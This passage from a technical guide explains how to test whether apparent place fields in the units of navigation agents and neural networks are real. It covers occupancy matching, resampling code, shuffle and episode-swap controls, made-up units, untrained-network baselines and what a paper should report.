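- Tortuosity is the length of a run's path through the latent space divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, so lower values mean smoother paths.

Exploratory agents did better on all three. Agents that sought the reward more often had more compact and less organised latent states.

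#### Whose routes did the measures use?

Shilova and colleagues describe collecting the latent states during navigation and mention no common set of evaluation trajectories in their methods, so the measures appear to come from each agent's own routes. The researchers roughly matched the agents to real mice in the length of each maze visit and in total experience. This controls for the amount of data but not for which nodes the agents visited or how often they turned back.

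Turning back matters because two of the measures depend on run length. If the latent states had no order, the expected values would be roughly as follows.

| Moves in the run | Spatial alignment | Tortuosity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 5 |

Two points are always in perfect order and form a straight line, so a two-move run gets the best possible result on both measures. An agent that often turns back has more short runs than one that takes the direct six-move route from the entrance to the reward. If the exploratory agents turned back more often, their routes alone could have improved both results. Excluding short runs would reduce the problem, and comparing only runs of equal length would remove it.

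The bias probably has the opposite effect on transition consistency. When an agent repeats one path many times, the nearest neighbours of a latent state will often be earlier copies of the same move, which have the same direction. This should help the reward-seeking agents, yet they did worse, so the result is harder to attribute to sampling.

Other evidence also suggests that the networks differ. Exploratory agents predicted the next node better on a measure balanced across transitions, which keeps a few familiar moves from dominating the average. Different experience very likely produced different networks, but it is less clear how much of the difference in the latent states comes from the networks rather than from the routes used to examine them.

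Because the network's only inputs in this maze are nodes and actions, it is easy to test whether a difference in performance comes from the networks' training experience or from the routes used to evaluate them. One could freeze every network and run each one on the same two sets of routes, one from an exploratory agent and one from a reward-seeking agent. Training experience explains the difference if networks trained by exploration do better on both sets, while the routes explain it if every network does better on the exploratory set, whatever its training.

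The difference could also be limited to nodes that the reward-seeking agents rarely visited. That would still be an effect of experience, but a less surprising one, since it would mean that a network is poorly organised where it had little chance to learn. Comparing only the nodes that both agents visited often in training would show whether the effect extends beyond rarely visited nodes.

The mouse results have the same limitation. Shilova and colleagues trained a separate network on each mouse's route and found better-organised latent states for mice that explored more evenly, but they describe this as an association because they didn't control where the mice went. They measured evenness by visitation entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* / log 127, where *p* is each node's share of visits. It is 1 for equal visits to all 127 nodes and 0.40 for equal visits to the seven nodes on one path from the entrance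 to a dead end.

They also mapped individual units by averaging activity over the visits to each node, which does correct for occupancy. Some units were active in a whole subtree, others at a few dead ends or along one path. But these maps come from one long-trained agent and one network trained on the routes of all the mice, so they don't show whether exploration changes place fields.

### Making the comparison fair

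#### Use the same occupancy weights

If a score contains *p*, as spatial information does, the simplest correction is to use the same *p* for both recordings. The mean activations still come from each recording separately, but the bins are weighted equally or by the average of the two occupancies. The unit in the first table would then have the same score in all three rows.

Weighting bins equally doesn't equalise the noise and can even make it worse, because a bin with two visits counts as much as one with two hundred. The comparison should therefore include only bins that pass the minimum-visit cutoff in both recordings, and should be reported with the share of the floor those bins cover.

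#### Resample to matched visits

Matching the number of samples in every bin deals with both occupancy and much of the difference in noise. *Neural circuit dynamics of drug-context associative learning in the mouse hippocampus* needed this because mice that had learned to associate one of two compartments with a drug changed how they divided their time between them. The procedure for two recordings is:

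1. Count the samples in each bin of both recordings.
2. In each bin, randomly remove samples from the recording that has more, until the counts are equal.
3. Make both maps and compute the score for each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random choices, 50 times in the mouse study, and average the scores.

The comparison should average the scores rather than the maps. Fifty random selections together contain most of the larger recording, so averaging their maps would restore much of the advantage that the matching removed.

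In the mouse study, matching slightly reduced the number of place cells detected but didn't change the main findings about that number. Most of the mice had visited over 90% of the bins in each session, so there was good coverage for matching. An agent with a habitual route may share far fewer bins with an earlier checkpoint.

The following function returns the indices of the samples to keep from each recording.

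```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def match(b1, b2, size):
    n1 = np.bincount(b1, minlength=size)
    n2 = np.bincount(b2, minlength=size)
    keep = np.minimum(n1, n2)

    def draw(b, n):
        order = rng.permutation(len(b))
        order = order[np.argsort(b[order], kind="stable")]
        rank = np.arange(len(b)) - np.repeat(np.cumsum(n) - n, n)
        return order[rank < keep[b[order]]]

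    return draw(b1, n1), draw(b2, n2)
```

The function matches time steps if it is given the bin numbers `b` of two recordings. If it is given the `cell` arrays from the heading-balanced maps, it matches every combination of bin and heading, so that a change in the direction of travel isn't mistaken for a change in place tuning. If it is given `pass_bin`, it matches passes, which is better when long stays are common, and the map should then average `pass_mean` over the selected passes.

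#### Check what the resampling does to the score

Resampling can change a score even when there is no difference in occupancy to correct. *Anterior Thalamic Inputs Are Required for Subiculum Spatial Coding* compared rats before and after a drug that made them move less and cover less of the arena. The researchers randomly drew samples from each bin, up to the smaller of its before and after counts, and repeated this 200 times. As a control, they resampled recordings to match their own occupancy, which ideally would have changed nothing.

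The researchers compared the maps using spatial coherence, which measures how closely each bin's rate resembles its neighbours'. They chose it over spatial information and sparsity because it was the only one of the three scores they tested that was resistant to the resampling. It fell by an average of just 0.015 in the control.

Their method could draw the same sample more than once, which probably contributed. Drawing *n* samples from *n* with replacement leaves out about 37% of them on average and adds noise to each bin's mean, which raises spatial information. The function above never repeats a sample, so matching a recording to itself leaves it unchanged.

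#### Choose which recordings to match

Matching many checkpoints at once can discard most of the data, because each bin keeps only the smallest count among them. If each of 36 checkpoints independently missed 5% of the bins, only about 16% would have data in all 36, while about 90% would have data in any given two. *Ketamine evoked disruption of entorhinal and hippocampal spatial maps* therefore matched only two sessions at a time.

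Matching in pairs keeps different samples for each pair, so scores from different pairs aren't directly comparable. For a curve over training, a practical compromise is to match every checkpoint to the same reference recording and plot each checkpoint's difference from it.

It also helps to know how much maps differ when nothing has changed. With an agent, one can record the reference checkpoint a second time, match the two recordings in the same way, and compare their scores. If noise makes up half the variance of each map, two maps of an unchanged unit will correlate at only about 0.5, so a correlation of 0.5 between two checkpoints would not show that the unit had changed.

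A recurrent unit's activity can depend on the agent's earlier observations and actions, which may differ even when bins and headings match perfectly. Only prescribed trajectories hold this history constant as well.

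## Testing whether a field is real, and what to report

An apparent field can come from noise, from the mapping code or from the agent's habits, and no single test rules out all three. It makes sense to run the checks that need only the existing log before those that need new recordings or other networks.

### Maps from separate halves of the episodes

The easiest check is to split the episodes randomly into two groups, make a map from each, and correlate the two maps over the bins that pass the cutoff in both. A field that comes from noise will usually appear in only one of the maps.

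The correlation also shows how much of the full map is noise. Each half has half the data, so its noise variance is twice that of the full map. If the halves correlate at *r*, the repeatable share of the full map's variance is

2*r*/(1 + *r*).

A correlation of 0.5 between halves therefore means that about two thirds of the variance in the full map is repeatable.

Smoothing makes two maps more likely to agree by chance. On a 30 by 30 grid, the correlation between two unsmoothed maps of pure noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03. With a smoothing width of 2 bins, the standard deviation rises to about 0.17, so about one noise unit in 20 has a correlation above 0.27, or about three units in a layer of 64.

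As with held-out prediction, the split has to keep episodes whole. If the agent acts greedily, all episodes from one starting position also have to go into the same half, or identical episodes will end up in both halves.

This check misses every error that repeats in both halves of the data. A map that isn't divided by occupancy shows the same visit pattern in each half. The heading unit in the agent that circles counterclockwise has the same false field in each half, so its two maps correlate almost perfectly.

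### Why slow drift produces false fields

The next check estimates how strong a field the same activations could produce if they were unrelated to the agent's position. Shuffling the activations among the time steps and remaking the map gives the wrong estimate when activation changes slowly.

Suppose a unit settles at 1 or −1 at random near the start of each episode and stays there. The agent enters one corner in 3 of 100 episodes, for 20 steps each time. There is a 1/4 chance that the unit has the same value in all three episodes, in which case the map shows a full-strength field or hole in that corner. Shuffling the time steps treats the 60 samples as independent, which would give their mean a standard error of only 0.13, so the false field or hole would be nearly 8 standard errors from zero.

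Comparing halves doesn't show that this field is spurious either, because all three episodes have the same value there. New episodes probably would, since three more visits to the corner would all have that same value only one time in eight.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons over 200 trials, with firing rates that drifted slowly and had nothing to do with the simulated behaviour. A standard regression test still gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration with real data, in which neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

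In Harris's simulations, testing on held-out data still produced false positives because the same drift ran through the training and test data. When he held out random trials, unrelated neurons appeared to predict behaviour in 100% of simulations. Holding out blocks of consecutive trials reduced this to 54% for a variable that switched between two values and 92% for one that drifted continuously.

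If the program resets the agent's recurrent state before every episode, slow activity can't carry over between episodes, so holding out whole episodes is much safer than holding out parts of one long recording.

### Time shifts and episode swaps

A better null keeps each unit's activations in their original order and breaks only their link with position. One way to do this is to shift the whole series of activations by a random number of steps. In a circular shift, the activations that run off the end return at the beginning, which creates a jump where the two ends meet. Harris found that this jump weakened the shuffled predictions and led to many false positives.

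A linear shift avoids the jump. It takes a stretch from the middle of one series and slides the other past it, discarding whatever doesn't overlap. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the cautious version of this test gave false positives in under 3% of simulations. The test assumes that one of the series is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over the recording. A recurrent layer whose state starts at zero breaks this assumption, so the test suits long recordings with the early steps removed.

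For short episodes, it is easier to combine the positions from one episode with the activations from another. Harris calls the equivalent for animals "session permutation" and recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings. An agent can easily supply 100 episodes. Because their lengths differ, the following code sorts them into groups of about ten with similar lengths, trims every episode to the length of the shortest in its group, and pairs positions with activations only within groups.

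```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
first = np.flatnonzero(np.r_[True, episode[1:] != episode[:-1]])
steps_in = np.diff(np.r_[first, len(episode)])
groups = np.array_split(np.argsort(steps_in), max(1, len(first) // 10))

def pairing(swap):
    pos, act = [], []
    for g in groups:
        t = np.arange(steps_in[g].min())
        partner = rng.permutation(g) if swap else g
        pos.append((first[g][:, None] + t).ravel())
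        act.append((first[partner][:, None] + t).ravel())
    return np.concatenate(pos), np.concatenate(act)
```

`pairing(False)` returns the real pairing after trimming, and `pairing(True)` returns a swapped one. Both maps use `b[pos]` and `activation[act]`, with the same smoothing and cutoff as the published map. One then computes a score for each map, such as the largest distance of any bin from the map's mean, which detects holes as well as peaks. If *k* of *N* swapped maps score at least as high as the real map, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1). To keep the overall error rate at 5% when testing 64 units, a unit should count as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/64, which requires at least 1,279 swaps.

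In the corner example, about a quarter of the swapped maps would have an equally strong field or hole in the corner, so the test would correctly find nothing unusual.

A swap keeps each activation at its own time step within the episode, so a unit that responds only to elapsed time has much the same map before and after, and fails the test. A shift breaks the link between activations and elapsed time as well as the link with position, so the same unit can pass.

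Swapping has to stay within one condition of the environment. In the shortcut maze of Liu and Borisyuk, a unit that responds to the pink wall may be more active throughout the closed episodes, when the agent also takes a different route. Swapping open and closed episodes would remove that difference from the null, and the unit would seem to respond to places along the long route. Harris similarly warns that in animal experiments, a third factor can affect both the recording and the behaviour from one session to the next.

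Very regular routes can make shuffle tests miss real place fields. If every episode follows the same path at the same pace, swapping activations between episodes changes nothing, so even a real place unit can't score above the null distribution. If an agent circles in laps of equal length, shifting its activations by a quarter of a lap moves a field to the next wall without weakening it.

A heading unit will test as significant against both nulls whenever routes are varied enough for the tests to work. In the circling agent, the heading unit's mean activation is 0.30 overall. Swapping episodes that begin at different points on the lap gives maps close to 0.30 everywhere, while the real map is 0.9 along the east wall. The tiny p-value is correct because the unit's activation is related to the agent's position, but the test doesn't show whether that relationship comes from place or from heading.

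### Made-up units

To see what apparent place fields the agent's movement habits can produce, one can simulate units with known responses, calculate their activations along the recorded trajectory, and process those activations with the same code used for the real units.

| Made-up unit | Activation at each time step | What its map reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1 | Errors in the code, since every visited bin should be 1 |
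| Fast noise | A new random number | How high noise peaks get when time steps are independent |
| Slow noise | A random number that changes gradually | How high they get when neighbouring steps are alike |
| Heading only | The real unit's mean activation at the current heading | The field that heading alone produces on these routes |
| Time only | The real unit's mean activation at that step of the episode | The field that elapsed time alone produces |
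| Planted field | 1 in a chosen region and 0 elsewhere, plus noise | Whether the procedure can find a real field |

The following code makes the less obvious ones. `step` is the time since the start of the episode, and `sector` is the heading category from before. Each sector can be much narrower than 90 degrees here, because the code needs only enough data for each heading, not for each heading in every bin.

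```python
def mean_by(category):
    n_c = np.maximum(np.bincount(category), 1)
    return (np.bincount(category, weights=activation) / n_c)[category]

heading_only = mean_by(sector)
time_only = mean_by(step)

def slow_noise(rho):
    z = rng.standard_normal(len(b))
    for t in range(1, len(z)):
        if episode[t] == episode[t - 1]:
            z[t] = rho * z[t - 1] + np.sqrt(1 - rho**2) * z[t]
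    return z
```

With `rho` at 0.95, slow noise stays correlated for about 20 steps. The best value matches the real unit's correlation from one step to the next, so it is close to 1 for a unit that keeps its value for a whole episode, like the one in the corner example. With `rho` matched this way, the peaks of 1,000 slow-noise maps give a threshold that accounts for the recording's routes, gaps and long stays.

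The heading-only unit's map is the prediction from heading alone described earlier. In the circling agent, it matches the heading unit's map exactly, which shows that the heading unit's field is false even though it repeated in both halves and beat the shuffled data. A partial match is harder to interpret, because the heading-only copy of a real place unit can have a weaker version of the same field.

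Changing the trajectories can show whether a unit responds to place or to something correlated with it. If the network is run on clockwise laps instead, a place unit keeps its field by the east wall, but a heading unit does not. Changing the starting positions similarly distinguishes a place unit from one that responds to the time since the start.

If only one episode lasts beyond step 150, the mean at each later step is that episode's own activation, so the time-only unit copies the real unit there. It is best to leave these steps out.

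### Other settings and other definitions of a place field

A field should also still appear after reasonable changes to the map's settings. Combining three bin sizes, three smoothing widths and three cutoffs gives 27 versions of the map, which a program can produce in seconds.

Changing the smoothing width is a good way to find fields that depend on a single bin. Increasing it from 1 bin to 2 lowers a one-bin spike from 0.16 of its original height to 0.04, while the broad field in the earlier smoothing example falls only from 0.90 to 0.69. Errors in the code and effects of heading usually remain in all 27 versions, so the made-up units are still needed.

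The number of place units also depends on how one defines them. In *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells identified*, Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021) applied four published methods to the same recordings from the hippocampus of four mice. The mice ran along a 200-centimetre virtual corridor while a microscope measured calcium in their neurons, an indirect sign of firing.

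| Method | What a place cell must have | Share of cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | More information about location than 95% of its shuffled copies | 47.0% |
| Peak | A higher peak than 99% of its shuffled copies | 34.5% |
| Stability | Similar maps in the first and second halves of the session, compared with other cells | 16.5% |
| Combination | A field of suitable size and height, active on at least 20% of runs | 3.9% |

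Only 1.1% of the cells met all four definitions. In a layer of 64 units, the highest share would give 30 place units and the lowest would give two or three.

Part of the difference comes from the shuffling. The combination method cuts each recording into chunks and rearranges them. When Grijseels and colleagues used the peak method's time offsets instead and kept the other criteria unchanged, the combination method's share rose from 3.9% to 14.8%.

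Grijseels and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated populations of 20 place cells and 80 other cells, using running data from real mice. With 100 runs along the corridor, about a quarter of the cells that the stability method identified as place cells were false positives. The combination method missed every field narrower than 40 centimetres or wider than 160. The peak and information methods did well throughout, and they recommend the peak method for most purposes.

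That is a reasonable starting point for an agent, but it has two problems to fix. The method only looks for high activation, so it needs a second test for holes. It also accepts heading units, because shifting activation in time breaks its link to heading as well as to position. Their more general advice, to test the chosen method on model cells that follow the movements in one's own recording, also applies to agents. One can do this by planting fields of several sizes and strengths, which also shows which real fields the method would miss.

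### Untrained networks and evenly placed positions

Even a field that really depends on place may have nothing to do with learning to navigate. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for place fields in networks built to recognise objects in photographs, some trained and others with random weights. These networks have no memory or goal and never choose a movement.

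The researchers built a virtual laboratory and took pictures at 24 headings from each of the 289 positions on the evenly spaced grid from the earlier example. They fed the pictures to several networks and classified the units by criteria from the neuroscience literature. A place unit needed a field covering at least 10 pixels of the map but no more than half the environment. A border unit's response had to be sufficiently stronger near one wall than in the middle. They measured directional tuning by how strongly a unit preferred particular headings.

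Many units met these criteria at every depth of VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, and most of its units had mixed tuning. A substantial share responded to both place and heading. The networks with random weights also contained units of these kinds.

With such even sampling, these fields probably arise because nearby positions have similar views. If a unit responds to some visual feature, even a random one, its average activation will then change gradually across the floor and be higher in some parts than in others.

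Luo and colleagues also used linear regression to estimate position, heading and distance to the nearest wall from a layer's activations. The estimates were much better than chance, even for random networks and after fitting on only 30% of the positions. Removing the units with the strongest spatial tuning and refitting the regression made little difference, no more than removing the same number at random. Removing the units with the largest regression weights worsened the estimates more, but the regression could still recover position from the remaining units.

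They conclude that categories such as "place cell" are unnecessary for explaining how brains represent space. The journal *eLife* judged the findings important but the evidence for this conclusion incomplete. Its three reviewers, whose comments accompany *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, raised several objections:

- The criteria were looser than those usual in animal research, and the example fields were weaker than those of real place cells.
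- Units that responded to place but not heading were a small minority, whereas many hippocampal cells have little heading tuning.
- The walls had distinctive visual features, so the results might not hold in other rooms.
- Estimating position from a large number of weakly tuned units is easy, and it isn't the same as navigating.
- Showing that a simple network can produce such units doesn't show that the brain's cells are no better. That requires a numerical comparison with real recordings.

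Another objection was that fitting the regression to positions turned the networks into spatial ones. Luo and colleagues reply that such regressions are standard and that random networks gave similar results. The objection also doesn't apply to the place fields, because they classified the units without using the regression. They say they were proposing a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain.

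The objections seriously weaken the claim about brains, but not the case for using an untrained network as a control, and the demand for a numerical comparison applies to agents too. One can build, say, ten copies of the agent's network with different random weights, replay the trained agent's actions through each so that occupancy matches, and count fields by the same rule. If the trained layer has 24 place units, training has added few of them if the random layers have between 15 and 22, and most of them if the random layers have between 1 and 4.

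Researchers should report which parts of the control are random. Lin and colleagues used a visual encoder already trained on navigation in a similar simulator, and kept it fixed while they trained the rest of the agent. Randomising only the layers trained afterwards would preserve what the encoder had learned, so it would test a different question from randomising the whole agent.

A field that appears only after training may not reflect learned navigation. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, obtained place units from a model that learned from visual input without supervision. The simulated animal's movement pattern alone determined whether the units represented place, heading or the location in view. An agent's movement pattern can therefore shape what its units represent during training, as well as distort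 their maps afterwards. A useful further control is a network trained on the same image sequences for a task without navigation, such as recognising objects in the scene.

Evenly placed positions thus remove one source of misleading fields, but don't show that the remaining fields come from learning to navigate.

### Does the agent use the unit?

None of these checks shows whether the rest of the network uses a unit that has a place field. Testing that requires changing the unit's output and measuring the effect on behaviour.

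The scrambling experiment by Lin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, was a test of this kind. It used the 128-unit layer directly after their model circuit. Scrambling the output weights of the 32 units with the highest spatial information made the average trip 2.6 times as long but lowered the success rate by only 4.9%, so the agent could still reach the goal almost every time. Scrambling the output weights of the 32 units with the lowest spatial information left the success rate at 100% and did not lengthen the trips.

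This is good evidence that the agent relies on those units, but weaker evidence that it relies on their information about place. Units in this layer output zero for negative input, and a unit that always outputs zero has no spatial information, so rearranging its output weights has no effect. If many of the 32 lowest-scoring units were nearly always at zero, they would be a poor comparison. A better control would be 32 units with similar average activation and variability but less spatial information. The high-scoring units could also include some that respond to heading or time.

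This result is compatible with that of Luo and colleagues, who found that removing the most spatial units did no harm. They refitted the regression after each removal, so it could use whatever information the other units held, whereas Lin and colleagues left the rest of the agent unchanged. A trained agent can depend on particular units even when others in the same layer also hold plenty of information about position.

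### Common symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most units show the same pattern, some of them inverted | No division by occupancy | Map a constant unit |
| The peak is in a bin with few visits | Noise or one long stay | Count effective passes, then record more episodes there |
| Rounded patches differ between halves | Smoothed noise | Compare with slow-noise units |
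| A strong field depends on three or four episodes | Slow drift in activation | Swap episodes within each condition |
| A field along a wall repeats in both halves | Heading | Map a heading-only unit, then replay the route in reverse |
| A field lies a fixed number of steps from the start | Elapsed time | Map a time-only unit, then vary the starts |
| A field moves with the direction of travel by one bin | Activations paired with the next position | Compare the logged position with the one the network received |
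| A field continues through a wall | Smoothing or bins that cross the wall | Remap with smoothing that stops at walls |
| A field grows during training as routes change | Different occupancy or headings | Replay the same actions at every checkpoint |
| Random networks have similar fields | Visual input or network structure | Compare counts and strengths across several random networks |

### What a paper should report

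- The layer, the checkpoint, and how the researchers chose the units in the figures.
- The source of the trajectories, the starting positions, the rule for choosing actions, and the number of episodes and time steps.
- The treatment of the recurrent state at the start of each episode, and any steps left out.
- The bin size and smoothing width in units of distance, and whether smoothing came before or after division.
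- The minimum-visit cutoff, whether it counts steps or passes, and the treatment of empty bins.
- An occupancy map on the same grid, with the mix of headings.
- The colour scale, with each map's minimum and maximum if the scale differs between units.
- The definition of a place field, the number of units tested, and the number that met the definition.
- The correlation between halves, the type of shuffling, and the results for made-up units and untrained networks.
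- The mapping code and the log of individual time steps, so that others can redraw the maps with different settings.
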